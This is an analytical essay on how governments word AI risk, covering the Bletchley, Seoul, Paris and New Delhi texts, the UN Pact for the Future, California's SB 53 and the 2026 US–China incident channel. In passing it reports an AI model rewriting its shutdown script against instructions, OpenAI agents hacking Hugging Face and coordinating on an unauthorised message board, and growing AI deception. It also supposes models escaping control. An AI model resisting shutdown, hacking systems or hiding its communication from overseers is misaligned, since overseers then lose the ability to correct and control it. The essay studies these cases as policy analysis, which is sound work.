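"Significant" and "substantial" describe size more than badness, so people also talk of significant benefits and substantial savings. The Bletchley governments declared that AI "poses significant risks" and that "substantial risks may arise" at the frontier, as quoted in Transformer's *Leaked*. They may have thought "substantial" was more serious than "significant", but they did not explain the difference in the declaration.

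"Serious" at least implies something bad, but governments apply it to very different problems. In the Pact, they worry about "serious risks to all women and girls" and call organised crime a "serious threat" to peace. In the annex on digital technology, they promise to close "serious gaps" in data for development. The Bletchley Declaration uses the same adjective for the harm that the most capable AI models might do.

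Governments kept the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration but set no threshold of deaths, cost or area for it. The Pact comes closest to a definition with a different term, "complex global shocks", which it defines as events with "severely disruptive and adverse consequences for a significant proportion of countries" and of the world's population. That definition relies on "severely" and "significant", which are also undefined. "Existential" is both undefined and ambiguous, since it can refer to the end of humanity or of one country, such as an island state threatened by rising seas.

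The noun after the adjective also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths and an even chance of 2,000 deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths. A government could therefore call both risks "severe", although one outcome would kill 500 times as many people. An adjective attached to "harm" describes only the outcome, so "serious, even catastrophic, harm" is more informative than "substantial risks".

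### Why "serious" sounds like "not catastrophic"

Someone who hears "Some of the guests have left" will conclude that others are still there. The sentence would still be true if everybody had left, but then the speaker would presumably have said "all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. It depends on a scale of words in which the stronger implies the weaker, as "all" implies "some". A speaker who chooses the weaker word suggests that the stronger one doesn't apply, or at least that he isn't in a position to use it.

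Every catastrophic harm is serious, so a government that writes "serious" suggests that the harm would be less than catastrophic without strictly denying that it could be catastrophic. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quotes Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". If Kyle had said "serious", listeners could fairly have concluded that he expected something less than a catastrophe. He was speaking for his own government and could pick the word he thought accurate.

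"Some of the guests have left" suggests that others stayed, but a speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding "in fact all of them". The Bletchley phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" works the same way, because "even catastrophic" prevents the reader from taking "serious" as the upper limit. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September 2026 wrote only "serious risks", which leaves the milder reading open.

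Taking "serious" to mean "not catastrophic" assumes that negotiators were free to use the stronger word, which they often are not. Suppose that 27 delegations would accept "catastrophic" and one refuses, so all 28 sign a text with "serious" in it. A reader who concludes that these governments have ruled out a catastrophe would be wrong about 27 of them.

The fact that governments could veto a word does not show that one of them did. The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 is easy to misread as a clear case of a veto. According to a Times report that Ó hÉigeartaigh relays, the United States stipulated that the summit's statement should not refer to existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. The final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains neither "existential" nor "catastrophic".

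But the draft of 30 January that Transformer obtained did not contain those words either, and the final text is almost identical to it. The other two American demands evidently failed, because the statement still mentions UN resolutions and a discussion of AI and the environment, and the United States did not sign. The Americans may have raised existential risk before 30 January, but it seems more likely that the French hosts never wanted it in. Their summit chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction", according to Transformer. The omission is consistent with her disbelief, but the dozens of governments that signed did not necessarily share it.

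### The thresholds that Seoul planned

"Severe" is the only one of the six adjectives that governments said they would make more precise. In their statement at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also plan to define the capabilities that could pose such risks.

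The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might be able or inclined to evade human oversight. The examples show the kinds of danger the ministers had in mind, but not how large a danger has to be to count as severe. It isn't clear how much help is "meaningful". The first example also leaves out a government that uses AI for its own weapons programme, even if those weapons could kill many people.

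Still, it is hard to read "severe" here as "severe but not catastrophic". Biological weapons can cause a catastrophe on almost any definition, and most of the signatories had accepted "catastrophic" at Bletchley six months earlier. The examples remove the suggestion of a lesser harm, much as "even" did in the earlier text.

The ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. A proposal for consideration is well short of an agreed threshold, and an ambition to develop one is weaker still. Others described the plan more firmly. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, a press release from the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, describes countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly's headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, called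 the thresholds red lines. A red line is normally a limit that nobody may cross, but the ministers did not specify what should happen to a model that reached a threshold. Because they defined the thresholds by the risk without safeguards, a developer might cross one and still release the model with safeguards added.

At the same summit, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This task depended on the meaning of "severe", which the governments had not yet defined but planned to.

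Before the Paris summit, the think tank Centre for Future Generations recommended in *AI risk thresholds* that governments adopt interim thresholds without waiting for better data. These would combine the computing power used to train a model with capabilities such as helping to synthesise biological material, replicating itself and rewriting its own code. Governments would refine the thresholds later, as regulators have done in radiology and food safety. The think tank also wanted governments to agree on definitions of terms such as "control", "alignment" and "frontier AI".

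The Paris statement does not mention thresholds or use the word "severe". Its signatories merely "note the voluntary commitments launched" at the earlier summits. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul statement, 21 signed the Paris statement, as did the EU. The six that did not are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the summit programme also left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris.

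The plan was only an ambition to develop proposals, so governments could let it lapse without renouncing it or breaking a promise. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not revive it, and the summit's declaration, reproduced in full by NewsX (2026), doesn't contain the word "risk". In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for "severe". That September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described existing threshold definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. It gave "meaningful uplift" towards biological weapons, which closely resembles Seoul's "meaningfully assist", as an example of a phrase too loose to enforce consistently.

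This failure has some technical causes. Setting a risk threshold requires estimating how likely a disaster is, and there is little history to base an estimate on. Capabilities are easier to test, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that it is unclear whether thresholds based on them keep risk acceptable. These difficulties could explain a modest or provisional proposal at Paris, but not why the subject disappeared from the text, which had more to do with a host who wanted a different kind of summit.

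### Fifty people or a billion dollars

A legislature can put a number where diplomats put an adjective. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that the state enacted in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" for its own purposes. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. The definition has several parts:

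- The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it must arise from a developer's work with a frontier model.
- The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or something like a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

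The law excludes harm from information that people could already get in much the same form elsewhere, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The number was also negotiable. An earlier California Assembly committee analysis gives it as more than 100 people, while the Assembly's September 2025 analysis gives the final figure of 50. The version of New York's AI safety bill that legislators passed in June 2025 also used 100, according to the Kiowa County Press. There is no scientific reason to choose 50 over 100. But readers can see that California's legislators halved the figure and how much this widened the law, whereas nobody can measure what changes when a negotiator replaces "severe" with "serious".

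Suppose a man with no scientific training gets a frontier model to help him make a nerve agent, releases it in a railway station and kills 60 people. The attack meets SB 53's requirements for the number of deaths, a single incident, and expert-level help with a chemical weapon. If the danger was also foreseeable and material, and the model contributed materially to the deaths, the attack was a catastrophic risk that came true, and the developer would have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

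Small changes to the story alter the answer. If the man could have found similar instructions in a textbook, the exclusion for accessible information applies. If the 60 victims were instead hospital patients who died because an AI system mistakenly gave them the wrong doses, the deaths would probably fall outside the law, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit anything like a crime or escape anyone's control. Under the earlier figure of 100, the nerve agent attack would not have counted either, unless it also seriously injured at least 41 more people. Under the enacted law, 60 serious injuries would be enough even if nobody died.

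All of these incidents are "serious" as the negotiated texts use the word, but readers can learn almost nothing from that label about how bad they are.

The nerve agent attack closely fits Seoul's use of "severe", since a non-state actor got help with a chemical weapon. The number of deaths makes no difference, because the ministers tied the word to what a model can do, so a model with this capability poses a "severe" risk before it has hurt anybody. If the attacker works for a foreign government, the case no longer matches the example, even though the death toll is the same. The Seoul statement gives no guidance on the hospital case.

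"Catastrophic" is the hardest of these words to apply. One Bletchley signatory could reasonably use it for a poison gas attack that kills 60 people, while another could reserve it for events that overwhelm whole countries. The Pact for the Future uses it beside "existential", which suggests the larger scale, as does its ordinary use in AI safety, where people worry about thousands or millions of deaths. California's threshold is far lower, and 60 deaths are enough to meet it, though governments at a summit might call them only "serious". Quoting California's definition to explain a diplomatic text will probably make the governments sound worried about much smaller events than they were.

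The Californian definition also depends on judgement in places. Lawyers will argue over "foreseeable", "material" and "meaningful", and the law's list of definitions doesn't cover "serious injury". But a court can eventually decide whether a developer misapplied the definition, whereas two governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration could disagree about every case above without either misreading the text.

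### "Existential" at the United Nations

The Pact for the Future shows that diplomats will accept a word as alarming as "existential". On its first page, heads of state and government declare: "We are confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks". They add that human choices cause many of these risks. The quoted sentence has no "may" or "potential", which makes it firmer than anything about AI in the Bletchley or Seoul texts.

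The UN library's record of the resolution, *The Pact for the Future* (UN General Assembly, 2024), lists it as adopted without a vote on 22 September 2024. According to the General Assembly's meeting record, however, Russia's representative complained that states had not agreed the text by consensus beforehand, as they had promised to do. The Pact is therefore weaker evidence than a summit declaration would be that every government would accept each word. But the complaint was about procedure, and it gives no sign that Russia objected to the word "existential".

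Negotiators may even have strengthened this sentence. The Youth Cafe, a youth organisation, has a version of the *Pact for the Future* on its website that appears to be an earlier draft. In it, humanity faces "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", so negotiators seem to have removed "potentially". The same version opens with "acute global peril" and lists "the adverse impacts of technology" among the things from which people suffer. The corresponding paragraphs of the adopted Pact refer instead to "profound global transformation" and mention technology only as a source of hope. If the website version is an earlier draft, negotiators kept "catastrophic" and "existential" but dropped the link between technology and suffering from these paragraphs.

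In the AI section of the Global Digital Compact, one of the Pact's annexes, governments recognise that they "urgently need" to assess AI's "potential impact, opportunities and risks" for sustainable development and for people's well-being and rights. They promise to mitigate risks and to set up a scientific panel to study them. They do not apply any of the six adjectives to AI's risks. The Compact's introduction goes slightly further and mentions "new risks for humanity" from emerging technologies, but that phrase doesn't indicate how severe the harm could be, only who is at risk.

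In the Pact, governments write that a nuclear war "would visit devastation upon all humankind", so they were willing to connect a particular technology with an outcome on that scale. On the next page, they undertake only to keep assessing the "existing and potential risks" of military AI.

Governments use "existential" in these texts but avoid applying it to AI. The implicature is stronger here than at most summits because the same governments used the graver word in the main text on the same day, so it was clearly available. A delegation could still have accepted "existential" in a general sentence and refused it in one about AI. The Compact also covers only non-military uses, and many of its negotiators cared more about internet access and development than about frontier models.

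The Pact does not list the risks it calls existential, so governments that disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction have been able to sign it without giving way. Those that fear extinction can point to the first page and argue that AI must be among these risks, while those that find the idea absurd can point to the annex, which does not connect AI to existential risk.

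## Misuse, unintended consequences and other words for the cause

"Catastrophic" describes how much harm AI might do. Governments use separate words for where the harm comes from. "Misuse" and "malicious use" mean that a person does the harm, while "unintended consequences" attributes it to nobody. "Malfunction" refers only to a machine failing, and "incident" only to something happening.

The choice of term matters partly because it suggests a remedy. Police can arrest someone who misuses AI, and engineers can repair a malfunction, but it is much less clear who should respond to an unintended consequence.

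### Why governments agree on "misuse"

"Misuse" is one of the few words for an AI danger that the G7, NATO and China have all used. It was in G7 texts years before ChatGPT. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), leaders promised to encourage industry to address a list of issues that ends with "potential misuse". NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 has a section on misuse. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026, the Chinese readout included a proposal that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026).

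Governments can agree on the word "misuse" partly because none of them defends misuse. The word implies that a use is wrong but lets each government decide which uses are wrong. A state that tracks protesters with facial recognition can sincerely sign a sentence against misuse, because it considers the tracking a proper use.

The word "misuse" also fits existing laws. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors, and most countries punish fraud and hacking. A delegate can therefore accept "misuse" without asking their government for a new policy. But criminal law generally applies to a person who did something, usually on purpose, so it fits badly when an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to.

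The word "misuse" implies nothing about the technology itself, so a government that wants to build advanced AI quickly can condemn its misuse without questioning whether to build it. If the government mentions loss of control, it concedes that a system might be dangerous even in careful hands, which raises the question of whether to build the system at all. "Misuse" also leaves out the developer's role. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, the company that released it has contributed to the danger, but the term draws attention only to the person who used it.

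The 2024 revision of the OECD's recommendation on AI refers to both "intentional misuse" and "unintentional misuse". A nurse who relies on a chatbot to calculate a dose, a task it was never built for, would be misusing it unintentionally. In summit texts, "misuse" mostly refers to the deliberate kind.

### When misuse is the catastrophe

"Misuse" is sometimes the accurate word for the cause. A man who uses an AI system to design a contagious virus and then releases it has misused the system, and diplomats who say so are not avoiding a blunter term. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that "small groups or even individuals" could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have, and argues that neither China nor the United States would benefit. Governments have described this danger more frankly than any other way AI could kill a great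 many people. The ministers at Seoul made help with chemical or biological weapons one of their two examples of severe risk.

This objection seems right about the cause, since "misuse" is usually literal. But the word doesn't specify the scale of the harm. It covers both the virus and a student whose chatbot writes his essays, so a government can sign a text that uses it without taking a position on which of these it fears.

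The other difficulty arises when a text mentions only misuse. A reader may then conclude that AI is safe as long as bad people can't get hold of it. Such a text omits loss of control rather than using a euphemism for it. The Chinese readout is not quite an example, since Xi also spoke about keeping AI under human control.

### Three unintended consequences

The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea of unintended consequences famous with a 1936 essay on the "unanticipated consequences of purposive social action". In his account, people act for a purpose and get results they didn't plan. Governments have since used "unintended consequences" to talk about tax rules, dams and much else, so the phrase sounds familiar and reassuring when they apply it to AI.

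Consider three cases:

- **A hiring tool.** Amazon trained an experimental recruiting system on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The system marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned it, as Reuters reported in 2018.
- **A market crash.** On 6 May 2010 a fund company used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. According to the US regulators' joint report, the program paced its sales by trading volume and ignored the price. Other firms' programs rapidly traded the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered.
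- **A system that resists shutdown.** In tests that the US non-profit Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote the script that was supposed to shut it down. In a few runs it did so even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

The sentence "We recognise that AI may have unintended consequences" covers harm from a hiring tool, a market crash and an AI system that resists being switched off, because people intended a different result in each case. An employment minister can sign it with the hiring tool in mind, and a financial regulator with the crash in mind, without either agreeing that an AI system might resist being switched off.

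The three cases differ in whether people can stop the system, which matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. Amazon could stop using its tool, and in 2010 an automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange was enough to interrupt the fall. In the third case, trying to stop the system may not work. A phrase that covers all three does not distinguish this danger from those that people can end by switching a system off.

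"Unintended consequences" can be ones that nobody foresaw or ones that someone knowingly risked. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist didn't intend to, but we still blame him. Suppose a company estimates a one-in-twenty chance that its new model will escape its control, and releases the model anyway. If the model escapes, the company can truthfully call this an unintended consequence, even though the release was reckless.

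"Unintended consequences" is an umbrella term and rarely a euphemism by the tests used for other phrases. The words around it can narrow its meaning. Bletchley's "unintended issues of control" refers to a smaller set of dangers because it includes "control".

### "Improper or malicious" at the General Assembly

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, introduced by the United States, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Kraus calls it the first major Assembly resolution on AI and says 193 nations, including China, supported it. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, however, so those governments did not necessarily agree with every phrase.

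In the resolution's preamble, governments recognise that the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems pose risks. "Malicious" covers deliberate misuse, while "improper" can also cover conduct that isn't meant to cause harm. The resolution gives two examples of improper conduct, acting without adequate safeguards and acting inconsistently with international law. The words "design" and "development" extend the blame from users to the people who build the systems. The phrase would therefore cover a company that released a poorly safeguarded model and then could not stop it, though "misuse" probably would not.

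The UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI attributes risks to "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use, which implies that harm begins with somebody behaving badly. But a developer could follow every known safety practice and still produce a model that resists shutdown, because nobody has a reliable way to prevent it. It is hard to point to anything improper in that case. One could reply that building such a system is itself improper, but I doubt that many governments thought they were agreeing to that.

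The harms in the same paragraph are mostly social, such as wider digital divides, discrimination and violations of privacy. Accidents come near the very end, where the governments recognise an increase in the "potential risk" of them, which is a double hedge because a risk is already only potential. The resolution also applies only to non-military AI, which excludes weapons. Further down, the Assembly uses the weak verb "encourages" to support ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, misuse and "incidents".

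The Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building that July, also without a vote, and in August 2025 it set up a scientific panel on AI. The panel's experts don't need 193 governments to accept their wording, and their language is much plainer. In September 2026 they published a brief on the misalignment risks of AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting dedicated to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a potential loss of human control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Diplomats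 at the UN now discuss the plain terms openly, but a consensus resolution that contains them is still some way off.

### The ability to deactivate

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version in November, after consulting other governments. More than fifty states have endorsed it. It is a negotiated text only in a loose sense, because the United States controlled the drafting throughout and governments that disliked the text could decline to endorse it.

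In the February version, states were asked to build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". In the November version, deactivation is only an example of how states should be able to respond to such behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". States should also have safeguards against failures, "such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences".

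"Unintended behavior" is more revealing than "unintended consequences" because behaviour is something the system does. A reader learns that a military machine might do something nobody wanted and that somebody might have to turn it off. This is franker than anything in the Bletchley Declaration about the same problem, yet there is little sign that anyone disputed it. The wording comes almost unchanged from AI principles that the US Defense Department adopted in 2020, and NATO included a similar passage in its 2021 AI strategy. To officers, it was ordinary engineering language for equipment that malfunctions.

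"Unintended behavior" is a mild phrase for a text about weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the narrower term "unintended engagements" for force used against people or objects that the operators did not mean to hit. "Unintended behavior" includes such engagements, but it also includes a drone drifting off course and landing in a field.

The declaration also assumes that deactivation will work. If a system resists shutdown, its behaviour is unintended, but the suggested response of deactivating it fails.

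The November text dropped the February text's more explicit provision that states keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi reached a separate understanding on that subject a year later. Endorsing states first met in plenary in March 2024, but China and Russia stayed out, and Kraus lists the declaration among the Biden-era efforts that "seem to have fizzled" or lost priority under Trump.

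### "Malfunction" and "incident"

A malfunction is a failure to work as intended, so the word suits machines whose purpose is clear. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which experts wrote with advisers from 30 countries, classed loss of control as a risk from "malfunctions", alongside unreliable answers and bias. The category is a little misleading, because an engineer might find nothing broken in a system that causes harm. The selling program of May 2010 did exactly what its users had told it to do, and a model that blocks its own shutdown to finish a task may be very good at finishing tasks.

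"Incident" is vaguer still because it doesn't suggest a cause, but drafters can define or qualify it to cover loss of control. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as an injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. If harm was only plausible, the event is a "hazard". An agent that escapes from a test and does no damage before its developer catches it would therefore be a hazard. California's SB 53 includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury among its "critical safety incidents", and the Paris Declaration refers to "AI control incidents".

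### The US–China understanding of September 2026

The world's two leading AI powers have used the word "incident" without defining it. During Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They issued no joint text, and each government published its own account with slightly different wording.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
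| 20 September | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, before the summit | a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security |
| 25 September | White House fact sheet | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |
| 26 September | Xinhua, in Chinese | 人工智能事件的沟通渠道 (a communication channel for AI incidents) |
| 26 September | Xinhua, in English | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
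| 10 November | Bessent, before the next summit | a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents |

The first version is from Sedensky's Associated Press report, *Bessent* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, in which "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua published the Chinese wording in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) and the English in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Bessent's November remarks are in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

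The two governments' sentences match closely. Both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits", the next round in or by November, and then the channel. Officials probably agreed the substance line by line, though each government published its own account. Neither account includes Bessent's condition about national security, so the published commitment is broader than his proposal.

The Chinese word for "incident", 事件 (*shijian*), is as neutral as the English one. It can refer to an attack, a scandal or a technical failure, whereas 事故 (*shigu*) would have meant an accident. Chinese also has a plain term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), but neither government used a phrase like "loss-of-control incident". Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the deal, combines *shikong* with *shijian* and reports that a British organisation had recorded 1,664 "AI loss-of-control incidents"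 by August.

Readers must therefore infer whether "incident" covers loss of control. Bessent's later remarks favour a broad reading. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A government has little reason to warn a rival about an attack it has launched itself, but good reason to warn it if a company's model has escaped control or been stolen. He also expected the two sides to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". On the Chinese side, the AI channel is one of the eight agreed points, while a planned memorandum on military crisis communication is added after the list, which suggests that the AI channel is for something besides clashes between armed forces. CBS News also took the term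 broadly. Its *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) links "AI-related incidents" to an earlier story about unexpected behaviour by OpenAI's systems.

On a narrower reading, the channel exists mainly to prevent misunderstandings. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US military analyst used an AI chatbot to process intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship. According to Huxiu's retelling of a CNN report of 18 September, the chatbot's report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. Bessent proposed the notification mechanism two days after CNN's story. Neither government has connected the two events, so the timing may be a coincidence. The case is still a useful test because it was plainly an AI-related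 incident and could have started a fight between two nuclear powers, but it happened because an analyst believed a false answer, not because anyone misused the chatbot or lost control of it.

On 28 September, a foreign reporter contrasted China's broad approach to AI governance, which includes human control, with a narrower American focus on safety and warnings, and told Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism seemed closer to the American approach. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position and whether the mechanism could serve as a framework for governing AI globally. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo replied that China favours the UN as the main channel for AI governance and is willing to keep talking to the United States. He did not take the opportunity to explain what an incident was, but spokesmen often avoid such questions,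 so this tells us little about what Chinese negotiators had in mind. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in state media, suggests that the wider dialogue could cover malicious risks, keeping systems "safe and controllable" and handling sudden hazards. That would include loss of control, but these are one commentator's hopes for the dialogue and do not define an incident for the channel.

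There is a good practical case for a neutral word such as "incident", because it lets an official use the channel before knowing the cause. A Tsinghua University scholar, whose views the newsletter aisafetychina summarises, warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In the first hours after an AI agent breaks into a foreign power grid, nobody may know whether a criminal, a government or the agent itself was responsible. If the channel were only for "loss of control", an official would have to diagnose the problem, and admit to it, before calling.

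The two governments lack a threshold for which incidents to report. Huxiu's British figures include 306 incidents in July alone, or about ten a day, far too many for a hotline between governments. The same commentary describes an open dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and whether one side can set the bar alone. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two countries to find a way to define "urgent safety concerns". On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. A week later, the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the system as something Washington had yet to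 propose. By 17 November, just before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. They promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. They used the neutral word "incident", but they also listed kinds of cause and described the event that would require notification. An AI agreement could do the same by adding "including loss of control" without changing the rest of the sentence.

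Even then, the word "incident" would fit some losses of control better than others. An incident happens at a particular time and somebody notices it, as when an agent is caught escaping. If people gradually hand so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back, there may never be a single event for either government to report.

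## Risks described as not yet understood

Governments that disagree about how AI might cause harm, or how much, can still agree that they know little about it. At Bletchley, they wrote that the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The phrase "risks yet to be fully understood" doesn't seem to appear in any adopted text, so it is best treated as a looser paraphrase.

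The paraphrase changes the meaning. The declaration that the UK government published describes the capabilities as not fully understood, which implies that companies are building systems without knowing everything those systems can do. A reader told that the risks are not understood could reasonably suppose that they might turn out to be small.

The word "fully" makes the Bletchley sentence easy to agree to, because hardly anything is fully understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and few patients had reason to worry. The sentence's closing phrase, "hard to predict", is more informative, because people can plan for something they can't explain much more easily than for behaviour they can't foresee.

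The passive phrase "not yet understood" also leaves out who lacks the understanding. Some things about AI are unknown to everyone, while others are known to the companies but not to outsiders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, noted in its preliminary report that government experts mainly receive the test data "that developers choose to share". Research can reduce the ignorance that everyone shares, but governments could learn what companies already know by requiring them to disclose more.

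### Five smaller words

"Unforeseen", "emerging", "potential", "possible" and "may" are mostly hedges, so they are not euphemisms in themselves.

The Bletchley governments "note the potential for unforeseen risks" from AI that manipulates content or generates deceptive content. "Unforeseen" is an odd word here because the governments had already identified the source of the risks, but they presumably meant that they could not list the effects. They do not apply the word to the frontier models in the next paragraph, where it would have been more alarming.

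"Emerging" is a stronger term than "potential", because it means the risk has already begun to appear. It also goes out of date, and negotiators who copy agreed language can easily keep calling a risk "emerging" after it has arrived. In 2023 deception by AI systems was at most an emerging problem, but by July 2026 the UN panel described it as "increasingly observed in practice".

"Potential" is useful to drafters because it can describe both benefits and risks. It sounds like praise in the opening of the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to AI's "potential to transform and enhance human wellbeing", but it expresses doubt when attached to "risks".

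"Possible" and "may" are the plainest of the five, but drafters tend to combine such words. "Substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse" hedges twice, with "may" and "potential". Criminals were using AI for fraud well before November 2023, so misuse in general was no longer only potential. The hedging was more justified for misuse on a catastrophic scale, which had not occurred.

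### A warning, a research plan or a reason to wait

The same admission of ignorance can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a draft begins, "The capabilities of advanced AI systems are not fully understood", and three delegations each propose an ending:

- "and developers must therefore keep them away from critical infrastructure until independent experts have tested them."
- "and we will therefore establish a joint scientific programme to study them."
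- "and we therefore consider binding rules premature."

A statement that a risk is "not yet understood" can introduce a warning, a research plan or a reason to wait, depending on what the delegation asks for next. A delegate who issues a warning treats ignorance as part of the danger, because nobody can rule out the worst outcome. One who proposes research treats it as a problem that scientists can reduce, and any safeguards will probably come later. A delegate who argues for waiting uses ignorance to defend existing policy.

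In joint texts, governments tend to call for better understanding of a risk without saying who will do the research, when it is due or what anyone should do in the meantime. This wording commits nobody to research, even though it reads like a research plan.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. "As appropriate" applies only to acting, so they promised unconditionally to understand the risks but left the decision to act for later.

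The British government followed up largely with research. It told Parliament that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report to help build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. It also launched an AI Safety Institute to test models.

Governments need evidence to decide well about AI risks, but by the time they have it they may be too late. The UN panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". Studying first is sensible because a rule based on a poor guess about how AI systems fail can burden harmless products and miss the dangerous ones, but it depends on the evidence arriving before the harm. Paying for more research only partly solves the problem, since AI systems keep changing while scientists study them.

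### From "especially urgent" to "remains important"

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February 2026, mostly concerns the spread of AI's benefits. It also contains the summit series' second sentence about understanding AI's dangers, which is close enough to Bletchley's wording that the two can be compared phrase by phrase.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
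|---|---|---|
| What governments need to understand | "these potential risks" | "the potential security aspects" |
| What else they need to understand | "actions to address them" | nothing |
| How pressing this is | "especially urgent" | "important" |
| What the governments do | "affirm" | "Noting" |
| Reason given | AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change" | none |

The biggest change in wording was from "risks", which are bad by definition, to "aspects", which are just sides of a subject. "Security" is ambiguous, because it can mean protecting people from AI systems or protecting AI systems from hackers and thieves. The rest of the New Delhi sentence suggests the second meaning, since the governments go on to recognise "the importance of security in AI systems". If they meant that, "security aspects" refers mainly to something other than Bletchley's risks and so is not a euphemism for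 them.

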